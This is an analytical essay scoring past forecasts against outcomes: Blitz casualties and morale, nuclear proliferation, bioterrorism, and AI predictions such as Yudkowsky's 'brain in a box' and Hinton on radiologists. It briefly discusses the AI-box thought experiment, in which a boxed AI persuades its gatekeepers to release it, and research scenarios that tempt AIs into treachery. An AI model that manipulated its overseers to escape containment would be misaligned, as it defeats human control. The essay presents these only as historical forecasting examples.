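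If 36,000 tons had fallen on large cities in sixty days, they would have caused 540,000 to 720,000 casualties at the rates Titmuss found, including roughly 144,000 to 180,000 deaths. That death toll is far below the forecast but more than twice the number of British civilians killed in the whole war. Much of the error therefore came from overestimating how many bombs Germany could and would drop. The Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 front-line bombers by 1939, but Germany entered the Battle of Britain in 1940 with 840 that were fit to fly.

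This case only partly fits the pattern of getting the capability right and the mechanism wrong. The planners correctly expected bombers to reach British cities in force and keep coming. But they misjudged the tonnage of bombs that would be dropped, which is partly a matter of capability, as well as the effect each ton would have on people.

### The expected collapse of morale

The planners worried about panic at least as much as about deaths. A committee concluded in 1924 that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. It cited, among other evidence, the more than 100,000 Londoners who had sheltered in Underground stations night after night in the winter of 1917–18. In 1931 another committee suggested a police cordon round London to prevent a mass flight, and before the Munich crisis of 1938 the Commissioner of Police asked for about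 17,000 troops to control the crowds. Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found little basis for the fear beyond "instinctive opinion".

The psychiatrists were even more pessimistic, and in 1938 eighteen of them told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss applied that ratio to the government's estimates and got 3 to 4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. The experts reasoned that soldiers had discipline and a group to hold them together, whereas isolated civilians would behave like frightened children. The ministry received evidence against this before the war, in May 1939, when a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told it that hysteria and severe anxiety had been very rare there.

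Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that the number of patients with neurotic illnesses at hospitals and clinics fell during the raids of 1940–41. In a sample of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists connected only about 3 percent with air raids. Suicides among women also fell, but this is weak evidence about the effects of bombing, because suicide usually declines in wartime and declined during the First World War even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland.

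People's actions are better evidence. At the peak, about one Londoner in seven spent the night in a tube station or public shelter. Fear of bombing drove more people out of London than the bombing itself did. Greater London lost 17 percent of its population in the weeks around the outbreak of war, before any bombs had fallen on it, and 12 percent in the year that included the Blitz.

Later historians have argued that the official account missed many cases of neurosis because people did not report them or doctors treated them as physical illness. Jones, Woolven and Wessely (2004), in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, reexamined the medical literature and found little sign that admissions for mental illness had risen appreciably. They leave open whether more people had physical complaints with no clear physical cause, such as indigestion without an ulcer. Croft (2016) found that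 wartime doctors disagreed about how much neurosis there was, and thinks official policy helped create the story that there was little.

If these criticisms are right, the true number of cases could be a good deal higher, but several million people with acute panic would have swamped the hospitals, which did not happen. We can be fairly confident that there was no mass breakdown, but much less confident that bombing did little psychological harm. Titmuss himself says that the most common symptom of disturbance was bed-wetting, mainly among children separated from their families by evacuation, so this harm came from a measure meant to protect children from the bombs.

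### Homelessness

Titmuss estimated that the raids drove thirty-five people from their homes for every civilian they killed. The estimate is rough, since his figures per ton imply a ratio nearer twenty-five, but either way the raids displaced many times more people than they killed. A ton of high explosive on a built-up area typically destroyed ten houses, made twenty-five more temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged another eighty. By the end of June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless, some of them more than once, for periods ranging from a day to more than a month. About one person in six in the London region lost the use of their home at least once.

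The government had the information to foresee this. In 1936 a technical report predicted that a 500-pound bomb in a street of middle-class houses would bring down three or four houses on either side and damage about a hundred more, and that people sheltering below ground might well escape unhurt. That was close to what happened in 1940. But nobody had yet given the Ministry of Health responsibility for the homeless, and Titmuss writes in *Preparations*, his chapter on their care, that the report's significance "passed un-noticed".

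Another committee, studying compensation for property, estimated that at least 500,000 houses might be destroyed or damaged beyond repair within a year. Titmuss's figures imply about three and a half people to a house, so some 1.75 million people would permanently lose their homes. The estimate was too high, since about 222,000 houses were destroyed in the whole war. The officials who planned for the homeless seem not to have used it. They assumed that most people would move in with friends and neighbours or flee to the country. Titmuss suspects that the dire casualty estimates made it harder to think about ordinary needs such as clothes and furniture.

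In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms. In July the London County Council asked permission to buy blankets for the planned centres for bombed-out people. The request was refused on the grounds that blankets would encourage people to stay too long.

The heavy raids on London began on 7 September 1940, and within three weeks 25,000 people were living in rest centres meant for stays of a few hours. *The Challenge of London's Homeless* describes a school in Stepney where 200 to 300 people shared ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. About a third of those in the centres had left home because of reports of unexploded bombs, some of which did not exist. The government then improvised quickly, and by the middle of 1941 the London region had rest centres for about 105,000 people and builders had patched up more than a million houses.

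### The cost of preparing for the wrong harm

When war broke out, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients in roughly two days to make room for air-raid casualties. The government had expected them to clear about 100,000 beds, but they applied its instructions more strictly than it intended. According to *Hospitals in Transition*, the patients sent home included people with early, operable cancer and people with tuberculosis who might infect their families. Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40 percent fewer civilian air-raid casualties than the number of patients they discharged in those two days.

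The beds then stood empty, and in November 1939 the Minister of Health told Parliament that about 13,000 were vacant in hospitals in the County of London, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 09 November 1939 vol 353 cc398-9* (1939). He insisted that sick civilians who needed hospital treatment were getting it. Titmuss found that the ministry was by then having to press voluntary hospitals, which were independent charities, to admit more sick civilians. The hospitals had a reason to resist, because the government was paying £100,000 a week for beds that were meant to stay empty.

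Some of this preparation was useful. In its first eight months the emergency hospital scheme admitted about 82,000 sick soldiers, and it brought better equipment and specialist centres to many poor hospitals. Titmuss thinks that expectations about the war shaped Britain's hospital services at least as much as the war itself did.

### Shelters, timing and heavier bombing

A defender of the planners could argue that the forecast failed because people acted on it. The same question arises about warnings that nuclear weapons would spread. In several South London boroughs bombed in December 1940, about half of the people with a shelter nearby used it. The Ministry of Home Security estimated that if all of them had done so, deaths and serious injuries among people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs would have halved. If everyone faced the same bombs, people in shelters had a third of the risk of people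 outside, and casualties would have been 50% higher without any shelters.

That would raise the rate in large cities from 15–20 casualties a ton to 22–30. Assuming a fifth of the population had also left, the rate would have been about 28–38 if they had stayed. This very rough calculation suggests that precautions could explain about half of the gap between the forecast of fifty casualties a ton and the outcome.

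Preparation is a weaker explanation for the absence of panic. Titmuss thinks people were helped by knowing that they could go to a shelter or leave the city if the strain became too much. But the services for bombed-out people broke down in September 1940, and the public got angry and complained but did not panic. When the government offered transport to everyone who wanted to leave Silvertown, a badly hit district among the London docks, only about 2,900 people accepted.

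The planners' forecast was also unlucky in its timing, since they had expected the attack in September 1939 and Britain got another year to prepare. According to Airminded, a sudden, massive attack at the start of the war could have been much worse than the Blitz, because cities coped worst the first time they were bombed. But Germany lacked the aircraft for one and was busy invading Poland.

The strongest evidence for the forecasts comes from Germany and Japan, which the Allies bombed far more heavily than Britain was bombed. Corum (1998), in *Inflated by Air*, counts 542,554 tons of bombs aimed at German cities and puts the deaths in Germany at between 422,000 and 500,000. That toll approaches the 600,000 deaths the British had feared for themselves, but it took fifteen times the tonnage implied by their estimate. The multiplier was about 17 deaths a ton, while the average in Germany was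 below one. Even the Hamburg raid of July 1943 killed only about 7.5 people a ton.

For Japan, Corum accepts an American estimate of 210,000 deaths from conventional bombing, or 1.3 per ton of bombs, and about 120,000 more from the two atomic bombs. The Japanese government put deaths from conventional bombing at 690,000. Corum argues, rather polemically, that this figure is inflated, but even 690,000 deaths would be only 4.3 per ton.

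After the war the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, studied civilian morale in Germany and Japan. It found that bombing had badly depressed German civilians, who lost faith in victory and in their leaders but kept working as long as they had the means. It attributed their continued work partly to the power of a police state. In Japan, most of the people it questioned said that before the surrender they had come to feel unable to go on with the war, and they blamed air attack more often than anything else. The Italian general Giulio Douhet, the best-known theorist of bombing between the wars, had expected attacks on cities to break civilian morale and end a war within weeks. Heavy bombing did make people despair, but neither population rose up and forced its government to make peace.

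## Forecasts of who would acquire nuclear and biological weapons

American officials in the 1960s faced a harder question than British planners before 1939, who knew which country would have the bombers. Dozens of countries were becoming able to build a nuclear weapon, and nobody knew which of them would. In March 1963, a reporter asked President John F. Kennedy whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25.

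Six countries had nuclear weapons in 1970: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and Israel. There were seven by 1975 if India's single test explosion in 1974 counts. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, a reprinted magazine article, puts the number today at nine, still one fewer than the ten Kennedy feared for 1970.

A month before the press conference, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy a secret memorandum naming eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within ten years: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, according to *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004). China tested a weapon in October 1964 and Israel secretly built one in 1967. India exploded a device in 1974, though it probably could not deliver a weapon until about 1990. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them. The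 other four countries never built any. McNamara was right about two countries within his ten years and about four in the long run. Pakistan and North Korea also built weapons, but neither was among the eight or in the longer table that accompanied them.

### Capability and intent

In June 1963 the American intelligence agencies produced their own assessment, the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems*. Like McNamara's memorandum, it listed eight countries with the means to build weapons, but it included Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa. The analysts estimated how long each country would need to produce a first device once it had decided to, whereas McNamara's memorandum had rated how much each country wanted one. The table compares both judgments with the outcome.

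| Country | Time needed after a decision (CIA) | Motivation (McNamara) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1–2 years | Very low | Never built a weapon |
| Israel | 2–3 years | Moderate to high | Built one in 1967 |
| Sweden | 2–3 years | Unclear | Did research, never built one |
| West Germany | 4–5 years | Moderate | Never built one |
| India | 4–5 years | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
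| Italy | 5–6 years | Low | Never built one |
| Japan | 5–6 years | Very low, but depends on China | Never built one |
| China | Already started; test possible in 1964 | High | Tested in October 1964 |

Canada needed the least time to build a nuclear weapon but never built one. Motivation was a better guide. The two countries with the strongest motives both had a bomb within five years, although ranking countries by motivation would have put West Germany ahead of India. Motivation was not enough on its own either. McNamara rated Egypt's motivation as high as Israel's but thought Egypt would need more than ten years to build a bomb. President Nasser asked the Soviet Union and China for nuclear arms, and both refused.

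Three months after Kennedy's press conference, his own intelligence agencies gave him a much calmer and more accurate forecast. The CIA's analysts wrote that political determination and strategic aims would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill in whether a country built nuclear weapons. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel would probably try. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) quotes their conclusion that there would be no "widespread proliferation" in the next ten years.

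American analysts were right about the date of China's first nuclear test, but partly for the wrong reason. Photographs had shown what looked like a reactor for making plutonium, so they judged that a test was most likely in late 1964 or afterwards. China tested in October 1964, but it used uranium, and the analysts had thought its uranium work was years behind.

*Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a Brookings Institution paper, surveyed six decades of forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons. On the whole the forecasts were far too pessimistic, and those by independent experts were more pessimistic than those by intelligence agencies. Yusuf attributes the early errors partly to the belief that technology drove the spread of weapons, which gave too little weight to what governments wanted. In 1960, for example, the British politician Denis Healey wrote that every country able to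 make atomic weapons had given in to the temptation. But Canada had not built a bomb, although two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that it had been able to since 1957.

A 1960 National Planning Association study used measures of industry and technology to list twelve countries that could produce a few nuclear weapons within five years. Three of them, France, China and India, eventually built weapons. The study may well have been right about what all twelve could do. It was a bad forecast only when read as a list of countries that would build weapons, which is how many people read it.

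Yusuf also finds that every country that acquired nuclear weapons had been on the lists of suspects, and that the weapons spread more slowly than most experts expected. The first finding is less impressive than it sounds, because some of the lists were very long. In 1966 Beaton, by then much more pessimistic, named 24 countries that could acquire nuclear weapons between 1975 and 1995. Only Pakistan and South Africa did. In one important case, a country got the bomb sooner than forecast. American analysts thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953, but it tested one in August 1949.

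### Why American estimates ran high

Jonas Schneider's chapter in *The Politics and Science of Prevision* (2020), edited by Wenger, Jasper and Dunn Cavelty, compares twelve declassified American assessments from 1957 to 1991 with what countries went on to do. Schneider counted only firm predictions, such as that a country would or probably would build weapons, and ignored statements that it might. Eight of the twelve assessments strongly overestimated the number of countries that would seek or acquire weapons, three slightly underestimated it, and in one the errors cancelled out. The assessments from the 1960s were the most accurate, while those from the 1950s and from the mid-1970s onwards were consistently too high.

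According to Schneider, analysts who lacked good evidence about a government's intentions relied on its technical capability instead. This inflates the forecast by adding countries that could build a bomb but don't want one, and by underestimating how long it would take those that do, because owning the right equipment doesn't guarantee a successful weapons programme.

The pattern across countries fits this explanation. The United States had troops and close contacts in western Europe, and its analysts correctly reported in 1960 that neither West Germany nor Sweden planned to build weapons. In 1974 they admitted having "no reliable information" about Taiwan's plans, but still predicted that it would probably have the bomb by the mid-1980s. In 1982 they judged that a facility in Argentina could have no practical use except making nuclear explosives, which Argentina never tried to make.

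Declassified assessments leave out most of the analysts' reasoning, so Schneider has to infer it. But the National Intelligence Council, which approves these assessments, reached a similar conclusion in an internal review in 1985. It found that analysts knew political factors mattered but could not say how, so they projected each country's technical progress forward in a straight line. This made it look inevitable that the country would build a bomb.

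*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* partly disagrees. It compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s, and finds that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race. It also finds that more information about intentions did not in itself make the assessments more accurate, contrary to what Schneider's account implies. In 1969, for instance, British intelligence thought India unlikely to start a weapons programme within five years. It promised ministers at least six months' warning of a test, except for a simple demonstration. Ministers received no warning before India exploded its device in May 1974.

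Two countries are too few to overturn Schneider's count, but they show a problem with the advice to study intent, which is that a government may not have decided what it wants. India's leaders kept the option of a bomb open for decades without committing to it. Even a spy in the cabinet could have reported only that they were undecided, whereas satellites can at least photograph evidence of capability.

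### Error or successful prevention

The forecasts may also have failed because people acted on them. After China tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defense secretary Roswell Gilpatric, how to stop nuclear weapons spreading. In 1965 it warned that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably set off a chain reaction in Pakistan, Israel and Egypt, and that Germany and other European countries would then follow. It thought this might begin within months.

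The committee wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It also recommended that the United States offer India protection against nuclear attack, reaffirm its promise to defend Japan, and prepare economic penalties harsh enough to make a country reverse a decision to build weapons. Johnson hesitated, then adopted much of this advice. He gave the treaty priority over a plan for joint nuclear forces that some European allies wanted, and in 1968 governments began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Schneider thinks the committee's warning decisively influenced this policy, although the intelligence agencies were far less alarmed.

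In 1975, after India's nuclear test, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Of the ten, only Pakistan and South Africa built weapons. The United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that gave up the idea of a bomb, the Soviet Union restrained its own allies, and countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on controls. Bunk's article attributes much of the outcome to this combination.

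Schneider reports that American assessments were still too high after controlling for this effect. Any such correction is uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of what countries would have done if nobody had pressured them.

We can't tell which forecasters were right about the effect of intervention just by counting the countries that built nuclear weapons. Suppose that in 1975 one forecaster gave each of ten countries a 60 percent chance of building them if the great powers did nothing, and a 20 percent chance if they intervened. Another forecaster thought intervention was useless and gave each country a 20 percent chance either way. Once the powers intervened, both forecasters would have expected two new nuclear states. If two countries then built weapons, both forecasts would match the count, and we still wouldn't know whether intervention had made a difference.

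Timing can help to separate them, because an intervention cannot explain a country's earlier choice to do without the bomb. By 1963, five years before the NPT, the CIA's analysts could say that Canada had stayed out by choice and that Italy and Japan were unlikely to change course. But timing is an imperfect test, because American security guarantees were older than the alarm. According to a 1960 assessment, European countries would hold back as long as they could trust the United States to defend them. An analyst could therefore be right about Italy only by assuming that existing policy would continue.

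The best evidence comes from the countries' own records, which can show whether a weapons programme existed, when it stopped, and what reasons officials gave one another for stopping. South Korea and Taiwan both started secret weapons work and gave it up under American pressure, which looks like prevention. Argentina apparently never aimed to build nuclear weapons, so there was nothing to prevent and the forecast was wrong. Schneider counts about 35 countries that took some step towards nuclear weapons, of which some 25 stopped before building one. At least some of the interest that forecasters saw was therefore real, and each of those 25 decisions to stop needs its own explanation.

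*The Oracles of Proliferation* (Pelopidas 2011) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to decisions not to build or keep nuclear weapons. The word "proliferation" comes from biology, where it describes cells multiplying by themselves, and Pelopidas argues that it led experts to see the spread of weapons as automatic. They remembered the countries that surprised them by getting the bomb but forgot that more countries had surprised them by not getting it. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had dismantled its weapons, but intelligence services stayed suspicious long after international inspections had ended.

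Comparing countries that came under pressure with countries that did not is hard because the United States pressed hardest where it thought a bomb most likely. The evidence suggests that forecasters were mostly wrong about the rich countries on the lists of the early 1960s, at least while American protection lasted. For some countries on the 1970s lists, they identified a real danger that governments then reduced. Forecasters could be judged more fairly if they gave two probabilities, one assuming governments act to stop the spread of weapons and one assuming they do not. Kennedy forecast only what might happen if prevention failed, and writers who quote him often omit the "unless" that made his forecast conditional.

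### A forecast of terrorism by 2013

In December 2008, a commission created by the US Congress and led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent published *World at Risk*. The commission concluded that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. It thought they were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one. It was right that biological knowledge and equipment were spreading around the world, which was one of its concerns.

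No terrorist carried out a nuclear attack or a mass-casualty biological attack in those five years. Two poison attacks in 2013 were not what the commission was warning about. In April, an American posted letters containing ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator. The letters killed nobody, but they could count under a very literal reading of the forecast, because US law classes a toxin used in this way as a weapon of mass destruction. In August, a nerve agent killed hundreds of people near Damascus, but the United States and its allies held the Syrian government responsible, not terrorists.

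There is also little sign that the commission's warning prevented an attack. When the commission graded the US government's progress in January 2010, it gave an F for the ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By its own judgment, then, much of the urgent action it had called for had not happened. Earlier action may have mattered more. Al-Qaeda had begun trying to develop biological weapons in Afghanistan before 2001, and the American invasion that year broke up the effort, years before the commission made its forecast.

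### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

The best-documented attempt at biological terrorism comes from Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the end of the world was near and wanted to kill on a large scale. Aum had thousands of members, some with scientific training, and a great deal of money, all of which many threat models assume terrorists lack. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died as a result. Its attacks with a chemical nerve agent, in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed about twenty people and injured thousands.

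For *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig and colleagues (2011) interviewed former members of the group in prison to find out what had gone wrong. They found part of the answer in its strict hierarchy, which made it easy to start and fund a weapons programme because nobody could object, but also distorted the work. Asahara gave important jobs to people he trusted, whether or not they were the best qualified, and secrecy kept the group from looking for outside help. The police were slow to act against a religious organisation, so Aum had years to try.

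Published science did not make up for these weaknesses, and research on *tacit knowledge* helps explain why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term for skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. He found that no laboratory succeeded by using written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made the laser work, and even that was not always enough.

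Later researchers applied the idea to weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends so much on experienced judgment that the ability could fade if designers stopped passing that judgment on. *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014) compared Aum with several governments' biological weapons programmes and attributed much of the difference in results to management. Programmes did better when teams stayed together and people could talk openly about failures. Secrecy and fear made both difficult, in states as well as in Aum.

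In the terms used for the hospital example, forecasters of biological terrorism were right about the capability, since governments had developed biological weapons, but wrong about the route, because they assumed that anyone who obtained the information could acquire the ability. The nuclear forecasters had assumed that anyone able to build a weapon would want to. The forecasters of biological terrorism instead misjudged who had the ability, since people with both the wish and the information still could not make the weapons.

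The need for tacit knowledge makes these weapons harder to build, but it does not guarantee that people who try will fail. People can teach tacit knowledge, a group can recruit someone who has it, and better instruments can make some of it unnecessary. Researchers have begun to test in laboratory trials whether AI can supply part of it. Some people also have the skill already. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biological defence laboratory, although a National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, forecasts about outsiders learning from published science would have missed the source of the deadliest biological attack in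 modern American history.

Danzig and colleagues do not find Aum's failures reassuring. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty. How much reassurance to take from years without an attack depends on the forecast. The commission's "more likely than not" within five years implies a chance of at least 13 percent a year, so five years without an attack are evidence against its forecast, but not overwhelming evidence. Someone who initially gave equal weight to a 50 percent and a 10 percent chance of an attack over the five years should afterwards give the 50 percent estimate a weight of about 36 percent.

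A forecast of 2 percent a year is much harder to refute. If it is correct, there is a 90 percent chance that nothing will happen in five years, and about a 50 percent chance that nothing will happen in 34 years.

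## Forecasts about AI compared with what happened

People who worried about AI in the 2000s had no real case like Aum Shinrikyo to study, because nobody had yet built anything like the AI they feared. They had to guess who would build it, what it would run on and how careful its makers would be.

### The small team and the sealed box

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, listed his positions in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008). He thought a well-designed AI would need so little data that "a small pool of programmer-teachers" could supply enough at first. Past a certain point, the AI would be able to improve itself, and each improvement would help it find the next. Its abilities would then far exceed human ones, perhaps within a week, though he thought his argument would still hold if this took two years. He expected the result to be dangerous by default, because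 researchers "with shallow insights" would have built the AI without securing its values.

In June 2011 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, and a listener typed up much of what Yudkowsky said as *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. He summed up his picture with a borrowed phrase, a "brain in a box in a basement". In this picture, a team much like the small AI projects of the time would find some deep new insights, "go down to their basement and work on it for a while", and produce a program that could rewrite itself. He guessed that about ten major insights were still missing. He expected the first prototype that really worked to run on a two-gigahertz processor, about as fast as the laptop he was holding. He was not very worried about governments, because he doubted that hiring more people or buying more computers would solve the problem.

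Large companies made much of their progress in AI by buying computers. They used thousands of specialised chips to train language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, on a large part of the public internet. In November 2022 OpenAI put ChatGPT, a chatbot based on one of these models, online for anyone to use, and its competitors soon released their own chatbots.

Much of the gap between the forecast and the outcome comes from Yudkowsky's assumption that AI projects would have incompatible designs, so that an improvement to one program would be useless to the others. A project that got ahead would then extend its lead as its improvements compounded. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had in other industries, and improvements to spread. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review that scores both men's predictions from 2008 to 2013, gives this point to Hanson. Nearly all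 developers now use neural networks, mostly of a type called the transformer, and a better transformer helps with speech, images and text.

The reviewer also thinks Yudkowsky was wrong to expect algorithms to matter far more than computing power. The evidence comes largely from 2012 to 2020, when the computing power developers used for training doubled about every six months. Better algorithms have also contributed a great deal, so this judgment is less certain than the one about shared designs.

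Hanson doubted from the start that a small team in a basement would build an AI that came to dominate the world. In Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which collects their exchanges, he cites the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose small team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. A few years later it had lost most of its funding, and it never came close to dominating anything. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

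Yudkowsky's forecast was also less definite than people tend to remember. In 2013 he wrote that he could not rule out an AI "developed by some large agency" with "huge amounts of hardware". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more open still, writing in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the AI project that succeeds might be a very large research programme or a small group, and that "a lone hacker scenario cannot be excluded either". The audience at Yudkowsky's 2011 debate with Hanson was divided too. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists had of theirs. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson, 2011) reports a vote of 45 to 40 for Yudkowsky before the debate and 33 to 32 for Hanson afterwards.

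Two of Hanson's judgments also look wrong now. He thought well of Cyc, a project to type common-sense facts into a database by hand, and he thought it slightly more likely than not that scientists would copy a human brain into a computer before anyone programmed an AI. The reviewer still concludes that Hanson did a little better overall.

The people who expected AI to stay off the network were mostly those who disputed warnings about its danger. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) includes a conversation from a July 2002 email, which Yudkowsky expected his readers to recognise. One person proposes keeping the AI in "sealed hardware" that can communicate only with its programmers. The other replies that an AI smarter than humans would talk them into letting it out. Yudkowsky once tested this by playing the AI in a private chat, and won $20 from a gatekeeper who had bet on resisting him.

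In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page accompanying their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall that sceptics used to say nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom. Developers have since connected their models to the internet, let them run code and offered them access to customers' email, because models that can do these things make more money. Yudkowsky and Soares are describing their opponents from memory, and Yudkowsky wrote the 2002 dialogue himself, so neither source shows how many sceptics relied on the box. But anyone who did rely on it made a serious mistake about how developers would respond, expecting them to be much more cautious than they were.

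Correcting these two errors moves a risk estimate in opposite directions. The estimate should fall somewhat if AI needs enormous data centres, because outsiders are more likely to notice a dangerous project there than one run by a team in a basement, but it should rise if developers will not isolate their systems.

Yudkowsky's forecast centres on an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability in weeks, or at most a couple of years. That has not happened, so we can't yet judge whether he was right about the capability. We can judge his picture of who would build advanced AI and with what, and so far it has been wrong. By the standard applied to Minitel, then, his forecast doesn't yet count as right about capability and wrong about mechanism. His reply, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, is a separate argument.

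### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiology is easier to score because it had a date. In 2016 Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

AI has performed well on some radiology tasks. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than four radiologists. A Swedish trial with over 100,000 women later tested AI in breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, the program decided which scans needed only one reader and marked suspicious areas. Hernström and colleagues, in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025), found that screening with AI detected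 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings.

AI took longer to handle harder cases. In September 2025 Datta and colleagues published *Radiology's Last Exam*, a set of 50 difficult diagnoses on which qualified radiologists scored 83 percent and the best AI model, GPT-5, scored 30 percent. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 percent, ahead of trainee radiologists. Newer models have probably closed more of the gap. Hinton's claim about capability was therefore right for particular kinds of image within five years, but too early for the full range that radiologists read.

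Hinton's advice about training was much further off. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year, 4 percent more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015, and hospitals had more radiology vacancies than ever. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than when Hinton spoke.

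Part of the explanation is that Hinton reduced a job to its most visible purpose, which is the functional thinking that Geels and Smit found in old forecasts about telework. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI cut reading time by 44 percent across all of radiology, it would free 0.44 × 0.36, or about 16 percent of radiologists' time. That assumption is generous, because the reduction in the Swedish trial came from removing second readings, which most kinds of scan never get. As with railways and horses, growth could offset the saving. If the number of scans rose by 19 percent, and the rest of the work rose with it, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before.

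Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and he may turn out to be right. Following his advice would still have done harm. Radiologists train for at least five years after medical school, so hospitals that stopped training them in 2016 would have run short from about 2021, when they were already struggling to fill posts.

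### A 2021 story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He wanted to know what a detailed and believable story about the next few years would look like, so he wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued up to 2026. A story written this way is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If each of five years had a 70 percent chance of being right given the years before it, the whole story would have about a 17 percent chance of being right.

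His account of the technology held up well. He expected the chatbots of 2022 to be "fun to talk to but erratic", and he expected companies in 2023 to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train their biggest models and to earn it back within about a year. He predicted that by 2025 researchers would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them run longer before answering, write notes to themselves and work in groups that he called bureaucracies. Developers now sell reasoning models and teams of agents that fit this description. In his story, AI assistants finally work in 2026.

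He also foresaw some of the reactions. In his forecast for 2025, safety researchers invent scenarios that tempt AIs into treachery. The results are confusing and shock no one, because other researchers can invent scenarios with the opposite result. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and agreed that this happened a lot in 2025.

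Some of his technical guesses were wrong. He thought new chip factories would ease the chip shortage by 2024, but most of them were late and the shortage got worse. He expected AI agents to come from training language models on games, especially the negotiation game Diplomacy, which he thought they would play as well as experts by 2025. The AI Cicero reached a high level at Diplomacy in 2022, but developers made agents mostly by training models on coding, mathematics and web research. He also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, but later told Collier he should have done more "napkin math", since processing the images costs a lot and would bring in little revenue. He wrote that self-driving cars did not seem to be coming any time soon, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities.

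The story's biggest miss was its forecast about propaganda. In it, AI-assisted campaigns boost much of the political content on social media by 2024. Political campaigns train models on polling data and reward them for content that shifts opinion, and chatbots gently steer their users towards approved views. By 2026 the internet has split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin. Mormons have built a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and payment systems. Most people stay in one territory, and it seems a miracle that the United States is not in a civil war.

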